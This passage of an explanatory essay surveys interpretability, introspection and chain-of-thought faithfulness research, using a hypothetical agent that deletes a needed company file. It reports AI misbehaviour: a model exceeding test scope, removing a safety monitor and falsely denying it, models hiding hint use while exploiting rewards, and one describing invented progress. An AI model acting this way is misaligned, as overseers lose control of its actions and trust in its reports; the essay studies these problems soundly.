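The evidence is thinnest on whether goals persist. The planned word had to last for one line of verse, but a goal of freeing disk space would have to last through dozens of commands, with error messages and long directory listings in between. The engineers could train a probe on the early commands and test whether it still works on the fortieth. Even if it did, the model might be rebuilding the state at every step from the instruction, which is still in the input. To check, they could remove the instruction halfway through. If the state disappeared too, it would be more like a reading of the text than a lasting goal.

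Training can give a model dispositions that don't depend on an instruction. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, and report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden in the model. These behaviours persist across conversations because they are in the weights. But a hidden behaviour could be a fixed response to a trigger, which would fail the test of varied means. A convincing case for an internal goal would need all three kinds of evidence about the same state, in the same model, over a long task.

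### Chalmers's log of beliefs and desires

Chalmers's 2025 paper proposes a more ambitious target, which he calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would record the relevant attitudes of an AI system over time, with each entry giving both a proposition and the attitude towards it. For the file server, a log might read:

| Moment | Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Before listing the files | Goal | The disk has 200 GB free |
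| After listing the files | Belief | tmpl_contracts is a temporary file |
| Before the command | Goal | tmpl_contracts is gone |

With such a log, the engineers could have answered the company's question quickly. Chalmers considers probes, sparse autoencoders and chains of thought as ways to produce one, but each supplies only part of what the log would need. A probe can track a proposition, but someone has to choose the proposition beforehand. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require that choice, but it mostly finds concepts, and something else would have to combine them into propositions and determine the model's attitude toward each one.

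The attitude is the hard part because beliefs and desires explain actions only together. The model could issue the same command to delete the templates because it believed they were junk and wanted to get rid of junk, or because it believed they were valuable and wanted to harm the company. Philosophers have long faced this problem in interpreting people, and one answer is to assign beliefs and desires together, choosing the set that makes the best sense of everything the person does.

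Experimenters can do a bit better with a model, because they can rerun it. The engineers could add a line to the input saying that the legal department uses tmpl_contracts every day. A model that had mistaken the file for junk should now leave it alone, while one that aimed to do harm would have no reason to. If the engineers had also found an activation pattern that seemed to represent "this file is junk", they could check whether changing it directly has the same effect as the added line. Such results would justify using the word "belief" in the log, in Chalmers's undemanding sense. A complete log would require a lot of work, because the engineers would have to repeat these tests for each kind of entry.

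### Who supplies the words?

A sparse autoencoder outputs the number of a dictionary entry rather than a word like "rabbit", so somebody has to look at the passages that activate that entry and decide what they have in common. Neurons have to be interpreted the same way. People can do this for a few hundred units, but researchers have turned to language models to do it for hundreds of thousands.

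In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. For each neuron, the researchers showed GPT-4 passages of text and the neuron's activation on every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. They then gave GPT-4 the description without the activations and had it predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of other passages. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description would score 1. Willison (2023), in *9th May 2023*, notes that the researchers also grouped similar descriptions and had GPT-4 name the groups.

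Most of the scores were poor. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, had a description that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variance in the neuron's activation. The scoring used both random passages and passages that activated the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, only 732 neurons had a description that scored above 0.7. A low score could mean that the neuron had no simple meaning, that GPT-4 had described it badly, or that GPT-4 had predicted its activation badly from a good description.

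The labels in this project therefore came from a model that was larger and harder to understand than the one it described. The score reduced this problem, because anyone could compare GPT-4's predictions with the real activations without knowing how GPT-4 made them.

Later projects made such labels easier to produce at scale. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A model of similar size wrote them, and on automated measures they were about as good as a human expert's. *NeuronScope* (2026) repeatedly revises each description based on how the neuron responds, and reports higher correlations than methods that write each description only once.

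Labels without a score deserve less trust. Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of model components, has two labels for the same unit of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4-turbo labeled the unit as responding to words that indicate personal names or locations, while GPT-5 labeled it as responding to mentions of a particular basketball player and to sequences of repeated numerals. Neither label has a score, so a visitor has no way to choose between them.

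A label can also be accurate but leave out what a component does to the output, which anyone searching for goals needs to know. Most machine-written labels describe only what activates the component. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the Llama model that pushes the output towards the name "John", both when the text concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's description in Choi and colleagues' database covers when it is active but doesn't mention John.

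### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the case against reading single neurons, changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata launched OpenAI's neuron-labelling project and works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models.

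His main example is the cat-and-car neuron. Looking at its images again, he noticed that a cat's face and the front of a car both have a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corners of pool tables and to V-shaped flames, while round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars. He thinks most neurons that seem mixed develop this way, from one idea into related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

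The Hindustan Times reports that in the essay Cammarata, working with current AI tools, judged about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning. The essay also includes preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer open model. He estimates that about 90 percent of its neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

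The 70 and 90 percent figures aren't directly comparable with the 1.7 percent from 2023 because they measure different things. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warned against reading them as a like-for-like improvement. The old figure counted neurons whose description predicted their activation well enough to pass a numerical threshold. The new ones count neurons that seem to an investigator to have one main meaning. Sampling error is a minor concern, since with 500 neurons it would move the 70 percent by only about four points either way. The 90 percent refers to poles, not whole neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only about 81 percent of neurons would have one main meaning at each pole.

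The claim depends mostly on the judgement about meaning, and it is easy to be generous. Given a list of things that activate a neuron, a clever person or model can nearly always find something they share. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that all of them are made in Italy. The remedy is to test whether the label predicts new cases, as the V shape predicts pool tables. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay's definition of a single meaning was too loose and found several of its examples still mixed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as saying that the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

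Nanda also objects that, even if every label were right, understanding part of what a neuron does wouldn't guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times's illustration, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the point is sound and fits Chalmers's warning that a list of active concepts leaves out how they combine.

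Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. His figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most parts respond to and still know very little about how those parts work together.

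Research that followed the essay has supported some of its claims about neurons. Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In Part 1 of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had shown that neurons describe a model's processing as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and had used neurons to trace circuits. If that holds up, researchers could trace at least some paths without training a stand-in or worrying about its errors.

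Combinations of neurons remain difficult to interpret. In a test on one Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer on each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number per token. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the number rose about twentyfold. Even 320 neurons in one layer can form 51,040 pairs. With a label for each neuron, the engineers would be much better off, but they still wouldn't know which of those pairs mattered when the model deleted the templates.

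## What does a model report when asked for its reasons afterwards?

The engineers could ask the model for its reasons instead of examining its neurons. Suppose one of them types "Why did you delete tmpl_contracts?" and the model replies that the file was two years old and the disk was nearly full, so it took the file for a leftover. This reply takes almost no effort to get, and everyone in the company can read it. Its value as an explanation depends on how the model produced it.

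### Where the answer comes from

The question adds a few tokens to the end of a long text containing the system prompt, the directory listing, the model's commands and the server's responses. The model answers it the same way it produces any other text, with no separate routine for explaining itself. Unlike MYCIN, it has no record of its reasons to look up, and it doesn't repeat the deletion to see what made the difference.

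The model can use more than the text when it answers. Attention lets it draw on its activations at earlier positions, including those from just before it wrote the delete command. Each layer can use only what the layers before it computed at those positions, so layer 40 can use the results of the first 39 layers but not those of layer 60. As long as the text up to that point stays the same, these are the activations that led to the command. If an engineer pastes the log into a new conversation with a different system prompt, or gives it to a newer model, the activations will be different, though the answer may read just as well.

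So the model may be able to use traces of the cause when it explains itself, but its training did little to encourage this. Predicting what people write didn't require using those traces, and the people and programs that later scored its answers normally had no description of its computation to compare an explanation with. An answer that cited the file's age would have earned the same score whether or not the age affected what the model did.

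The activations also leave out one part of the cause, which is the random choice of token. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.6 to deleting the file and 0.4 to skipping it, and the program that picks tokens happened to pick deletion. A fully accurate answer would mention that the model could easily have skipped the file instead. People rarely explain their actions that way, so the model's training data contains few examples of such answers.

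The model could have reached its answer about age and disk space in three ways. It could have inferred the answer from the transcript, which shows the file's date and the disk's free space, as an outsider would. It could have drawn on the many explanations people have written for deleting files, which tend to mention age and space. Or it could have had real access, meaning the internal state that led to the command also shaped the answer. The answer would read the same in each case, and a single answer can mix all three.

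When a model explains why it deleted a file, one way to check whether the explanation required access to its own activations is to give the transcript to a different model and ask it the same question. If the second model gives the same explanation, the first could have given its answer without that access. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, favours a definition of introspection from Song and colleagues that is based on this idea. On their definition, a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computing or less.

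Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that language models can report the reasons for their answers. They argue that a model's explanation comes from the same process as its answer, and that this process has no access to information about itself. They are right that the process is the same, but the claim about access is too strong as a general claim, because earlier activations are available to the model. Only experiments can show whether the model uses them.

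### Carrying the one

In at least one case, researchers know both how a model reached an answer and how the model explained it afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

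The model needs both paths to get the answer. For example, if the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The explanation was plausible because every step is correct and leads to 95. But it was unfaithful, because the researchers found two parallel paths instead of a carrying step.

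The researchers suggested that Claude had learned to add from sums and to explain addition from people's written explanations. It needed a working method to predict the token after "36 + 59 =", and training produced one without anyone describing it. It needed the words "carry the 1" to predict what people write when they explain a sum.

Claude's mistakes would not easily have exposed the difference. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but so does a system whose rough estimate is ten too low. An investigator would have to compare many sums, because forgetting to carry can only cause errors in sums that need a carry, while a bad estimate could also cause errors in sums that don't, such as 32 + 53.

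### Four identical pairs of stockings

People also give sensible explanations that miss the cause. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In a shop, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

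Nisbett and Wilson then asked people why they had made their choice, and nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

They proposed that people answer such questions from shared ideas about why someone would prefer one thing to another, and that those ideas don't include the position of a pair of stockings. As support, they cited other experiments in which observers who only heard about a situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. Giving the transcript to a second model is a similar test.

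Claude's account of its addition fits the pattern well, but the comparison is limited because the stocking result holds only for the group. Each person chose once, and about a quarter would have picked the rightmost pair by chance, so nobody can tell whether position decided a particular shopper's choice. Researchers can learn more about a model's individual choice, because they can present the same options again in a different order.

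The shared ideas about why people act as they do also fit people better than models. A shopper who guesses at her own reasons is applying a theory about human beings to a human being. Claude explained its own addition with a theory about how humans add, although it adds differently. Even if both are guessing, there is no reason to expect a model's guesses about itself to be as good as a person's.

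Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgements, but accepted that people can know what they are attending to, feeling or planning. It is much less clear what a language model can report about itself.

### Planting a word in the activations

To check a report about an internal state, a researcher has to know what the state was. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, got around this by creating the state. The method, concept injection, starts by recording a model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread". Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a direction v that stands for bread. The researcher then adds this direction to the activations during a different conversation:

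a ← a + s × v

Here s sets the strength of the injection. In that conversation, the researcher tells the model that someone may have injected a thought into its activations and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identifies the concept correctly. This rules out cases where the model starts writing about bread and then infers from its own text that the injected thought was about bread.

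With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. The production models never reported detecting an injection in 100 trials without one, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below about 3 percent, and chance can't explain the successes. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, and found that they didn't on unrelated questions to which it normally answers no.

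This is good evidence of some real access, but the model failed four times out of five under the best conditions the researchers found. They had also told it what to look for. When they asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 trials suggested that the model had recognised the injection. An engineer who asks why a file is gone gives even less of a hint. A correct report can also contain invented details. In one example, Claude described an injected pattern as standing out unnaturally, which Lindsey thinks may be embellishment.

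Other researchers have found similar abilities with similar gaps. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model played the assistant character it had learned in later training, so they conclude that this training, rather than the first stage, largely brings out the ability. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. The models often detected that something was wrong but did not reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

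Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking for reasons after the fact. The researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but they wrote Claude's answer themselves, for example "bread". When they asked Claude whether it had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. When they reran the conversation with the direction for "bread" added to the activations from before the answer, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word.

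The text was identical in both versions, so Claude must have been drawing on its earlier activations. Injecting "bread" after the answer didn't produce a similar effect. A good self-explanation needs this kind of access to a past state. But when Claude accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, when in fact the researchers had injected it.

The company's model could make the same mistake. It might correctly report, from its activations at the time, that it was going to delete tmpl_contracts, but then invent the reason.

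### The part a model can put into words

If a model can report some internal states, it would help to know which ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for them mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, either immediately or later on. The calculation, leaving out a rescaling step, is

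J = average of ∂(last-layer activation) / ∂a

token scores = W J a

J measures how much a small change in the activation a would change the activation in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. W is the model's final step, which turns the last layer into a score for each token. The researchers averaged J across a thousand texts. Averaging picks out concepts the model is generally ready to talk about and plays down any that affected its words in only one text.

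In a simple test, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer, and Claude said soccer. When the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude said rugby.

To measure how much of a concept this reportable part makes up, the researchers then took directions for whole concepts, found as in the injection experiments, and split each into a reportable part and a remainder. The reportable part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Yet swapping just that part brought the new concept into Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder, though both changes were the same size. Some of this gap follows from the method, because the researchers had selected the directions for their effect on the model's output.

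The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

The researchers found something similar with line lengths. When Claude continues text with line breaks at a regular width, it breaks its own lines in about the right place, so it must be tracking their length. No numbers appeared in the reportable part while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the reportable part and Claude answered 46. The same swap now changed its answer to 65.

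So information can guide what a model does without the model being able to report it. If the company's model deleted the templates because of a routine association between "tmp" and junk, it might be unable to report that association, as with the line lengths. An explanation that cited the file's age instead would not be an attempt to hide the cause. A sincere-sounding denial that the name mattered would also be weak evidence, because it would come from a part of the model's processing that didn't cause the deletion.

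The line-length result also shows that a question can bring information into the reportable part. This is encouraging but limited, because the answer "46" is correct about the text but doesn't show that the length caused the line break. Similarly, an engineer who asks whether the file's name begins with tmp will probably get a correct yes, but she still won't know whether the name mattered.

This gap affects any "why" question. Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as producing a flat collection of concepts. In one example, Claude has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The method finds "spider" inside the model, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The readout shows that the model is representing a spider, but the swap was needed to show that this representation led to the 8. The model may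 well combine its concepts in ways that the method can't detect, but the researchers haven't shown that the model can report which of those concepts caused its answer.

Arithmetic seems to show the same division. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, all in the reportable form. It could presumably name those intermediate results correctly, but it may be as unable to report how it added 4 and 17 as Claude 3.5 Haiku was to report its two paths.

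A model can also fail to mention something that it could report. During a safety test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditor's program returned fabricated search results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The words "fake" and "injection" scored highly inside the model as it read the results, which suggests that it had recognised a trick. That state was in the reportable form, but the model's reply mentioned neither it nor the search results, and described invented research progress instead.

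The method finds only concepts with a single-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readouts. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it isn't enough on its own to monitor a model for bad intentions, partly because a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the reportable part, as the handling of line breaks does.

### Can training make the explanations more faithful?

Ordinary training doesn't compare a model's explanations with the causes of its answers, but developers could add training that does. This requires correct explanations to train on, which are hard to find. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built them by testing the model itself.

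Take the sentence "I hate waking up early", which a model classifies as negative. The researchers blanked out each word in turn and measured how far the model's probability for its own answer fell:

influence of a word = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the word)

If blanking out "hate" lowered the probability of the model's answer from 0.95 to 0.40, and no other word had a bigger effect, then "hate" counted as the correct explanation. The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on 50,000 such examples at a time. Some explanations named the word, others rewrote the sentence with the word blanked out, and others replaced the word to produce the opposite answer. An explanation counted as faithful if making the change it indicated changed the model's answer.

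Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style of explanation, and fell in three. For the larger model on sentiment, the share of faithful one-word explanations rose from 14 to 25.5 percent. The test is hard to pass because often no single word decides the answer. Even the words the researchers had picked for training changed the answer only about 30 percent of the time. Training the models on the correct sentiment labels instead made little difference, so the gain came from the explanations.

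The improvement carried over to new tasks only weakly. A model trained to name the decisive word for sentiment improved by 7.2 percentage points when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points when sorting news stories by topic. Training in the other two styles mostly failed to carry over. Within a task, though, training in one style often helped with the others.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) studied explanations written in ordinary sentences. They asked a model a question, inserted a word or a hint, and asked again. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

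The researchers first trained two models with about 8 billion weights each to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models got much better at this. But when asked to explain their answers, the models often gave generic explanations or wrote that the word had made no difference. Like Claude with the fabricated search results, they failed to disclose something they could detect.

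Reinforcement learning worked better. The model received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The test score was the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion scores 0. With random words, the scores rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The insertion had changed the answer in half the test cases, so if errors were evenly divided between the two halves, the models got about 77 and 70 percent of cases right, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

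The other insertions were hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For these, the paper reports identical scores for both kinds of training, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the results for random words are safer to rely on. Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge that before training they labelled which insertions mattered, and that they didn't update the labels as the models changed. So some of the improvement may have come from the models' answers shifting to fit the old labels.

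They report that the gains carried over to questions from new datasets, but much less well to a new kind of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints, or about 59 percent correct by the same conversion. Qwen didn't show this effect, and training on hints didn't help with random words.

It also isn't clear that the trained models are examining their own processing. They may have learned which words tend to change answers, which an outside observer could learn too. A good check would be to train a second model on the same examples and see whether it explains the first model's answers equally well. Researchers disagree about a similar experiment, which Lindsey describes. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same task. Song and colleagues replied that models are better at predicting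 models similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself.

Other training experiments begin with something known about the model's internals. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name concepts that researchers had injected, including "volcano", which hadn't come up in training. This tests the model's answers against an actual internal state, but naming an injected concept is much less than explaining a decision. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes, comes closer to testing such explanations. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to different attributes of the options. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

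Cheah's and Doi's methods score explanations only on whether they identify which changes to the input change the answer, so they would not correct Claude's claim that it carried the one. Changing 59 to 58 changes the sum whether a system carries or combines two paths, so the training program would give both explanations the same score. The company has less need to know about such inner steps. If its model had learned to say "I deleted it because its name began with tmp", the engineers could have protected the right files. But they would have to include file names in the training, because, given the score of 0.178, they have little reason to expect a model trained on other influences to mention this one.

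## Is a plan or reasoning written before the act a better guide?

Reasoning that the company's model writes before it deletes the templates can affect the deletion, while an explanation written afterward can't. The earlier text is therefore more likely to reveal the cause. But it can still leave out whatever caused the deletion, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become a less reliable guide.

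### What writing adds to the computation

Suppose the company's model has 60 layers. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, so however long the text is, the model can't internally complete a chain of dependent steps that needs more than 60 layers. Writing out the steps removes this limit, because each new token goes back in at the first layer.

Suppose a model has to find the file at the end of a hundred shortcuts, each pointing to the next. If it follows one shortcut per layer, it runs out of layers before reaching the file. If it writes down where each shortcut leads, it only has to follow one at a time, and anyone can read the intermediate results in the text.

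But the text needn't carry the whole computation. The input can affect the command by two routes:

input → written reasoning → command

input → command

The second route runs through the activations alone, and any computation that fits within 60 layers can take it. Treating a name that begins with tmp as a sign of junk probably takes only a few layers. The model could write three careful sentences about the file's age and the full disk and still delete the file because of its name.

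The text can also cause the command and misreport the reason for it. Suppose the letters tmp made the model likely to write "This file is a leftover", and that sentence led to the delete command. If the engineers removed the sentence, the model might not delete the file, which would show that the sentence was a cause. But the sentence doesn't mention the letters that led the model to write it.

Researchers can measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning by editing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, and checked whether the answers changed. The effect varied substantially between tasks. The engineers could change "two years old" to "two days old" in their model's reasoning and let the model continue. If it still deleted the file, the statement about age probably made no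 difference. If it kept the file, they would know that the statement mattered, but not why the model had brought up age.

### Reasoning, scripts and stated intentions

The company could ask its model to write several kinds of text before it deletes anything. In reasoning, the model sets out considerations, such as "The disk is nearly full and nobody seems to use this file", and draws a conclusion. A script is a list of commands for another program to run. In a statement of intention, the model says what it will or won't do, such as "I'll delete only backups older than ninety days".

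A script offers the best guarantee, as long as something other than the model runs it. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate a question into a program, for example in Python, and then had ordinary software run the program to get the answer. The software used nothing but the program, so the program was a faithful account of how the software reached the answer. If the company's model wrote a script to delete every file whose name begins with tmp, an engineer could spot the problem before anyone ran it.

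The guarantee doesn't cover how the model came to write the script. If the script lists files one by one, including tmpl_contracts, it correctly shows that the file will be deleted but not why the model put it on the list. The guarantee also fails if the model carries out the plan itself, because the plan is then just more text in its input. And the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into a program. A script that deletes backups by age would be easy to write, but one that works out which files the legal department would still need would be much harder.

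A stated intention is easy to check against the log, but nothing forces the model to keep to it, even when the model has stated the rules correctly. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated cybersecurity tasks with a limited scope. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra's reasoning often showed that it recognised these limits before it went beyond them. It completed a simulated attack on outside targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

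A model can recognise a limit without intending to respect it, and the 29.2 percent figure covers completed attacks, including any in which Astra never mentioned the limits. Astra went beyond the limits much less often when the researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope, so part of the problem may have been how it interpreted its instructions. An engineer who saw the ninety-day rule stated correctly in her model's reasoning would still have to check the commands.

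Earlier reasoning can nevertheless reveal more than a later answer. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech news report, describes how Astra removed a safety monitor from a program it was editing in October 2026. When the developer asked about this, Astra falsely denied it. But in its reasoning while working, Astra had considered the monitor and taken the task as permission to remove it.

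### Slipping the model a hint

Researchers measure how often reasoning omits a real influence by adding an influence to the prompt themselves. The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who used misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the design to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint in the prompt. One hint mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and another hid the answer in made-up metadata. The researchers then calculated

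faithfulness = (cases where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (cases where the model used the hint)

Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and R1 in 39 percent. For more worrying hints, including a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

On average, chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Faithfulness also tended to be lower on harder questions, where people might most want to read the reasoning.

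Chen and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness by training Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, which they expected to make it rely more on its written reasoning. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In another experiment, they rewarded wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. The reward depended only on the answer, so admitting to the hint did not increase it.

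Young's 2026 study extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. Among those 10,276, the share in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

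The low rates from 2025 don't hold for every reasoning model, and the rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates that varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than chance. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young summarises, R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent.

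Young also searched for keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of final answers. He suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A keyword search can't establish that, because a model might mention the professor's opinion only to reject it. But the gap suggests that someone who reads only the answer will miss a good deal of what is in the reasoning.

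### Reasoning text as a working tool

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that these experiments are the wrong test of a chain of thought. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the text to a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" in one pass through its layers, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. If a hint is too complicated for one pass, the model has to work it out in the text, where the work should be visible.

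To test this, METR wrote 131 clues, from very simple to complex. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were maths problems with whole-number answers that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The multiple-choice questions in Anthropic's original experiments had left room for lucky guesses. METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing out its reasoning. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 percent or less, METR classed the clue as needing written reasoning.

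Under METR's strict definition of faithful reasoning, the text had to acknowledge the clue, and models often failed to do this even when the clue was complex. METR also used a relaxed definition, under which the text could instead show every major step in working the clue out. In one example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. The text gives a false source for the calculation but shows the steps, so it is faithful only under the relaxed definition. In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed to meet this definition.

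METR then gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions and the reasoning, but not the clues, and had it judge whether the first model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3 percent of the runs that had used one and cleared 96.2 percent of those that hadn't. It caught about 99 percent even when the clue was simple enough to use without writing anything out. If a model reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it, the missing work is suspicious whatever reason the model gives.

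If misbehaviour were rare, as people hope it is, most of the detector's flags would be false alarms. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would flag about 39 runs in every thousand, and 38 of those would not have used one. METR also had to prompt the models in an unnatural way to get them to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time. METR worried that this prompting might have made the models mention the clues unusually often, so it had people try to get the models to hide their reasoning. It reports that its results held up against modest attempts. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues the opposing case.

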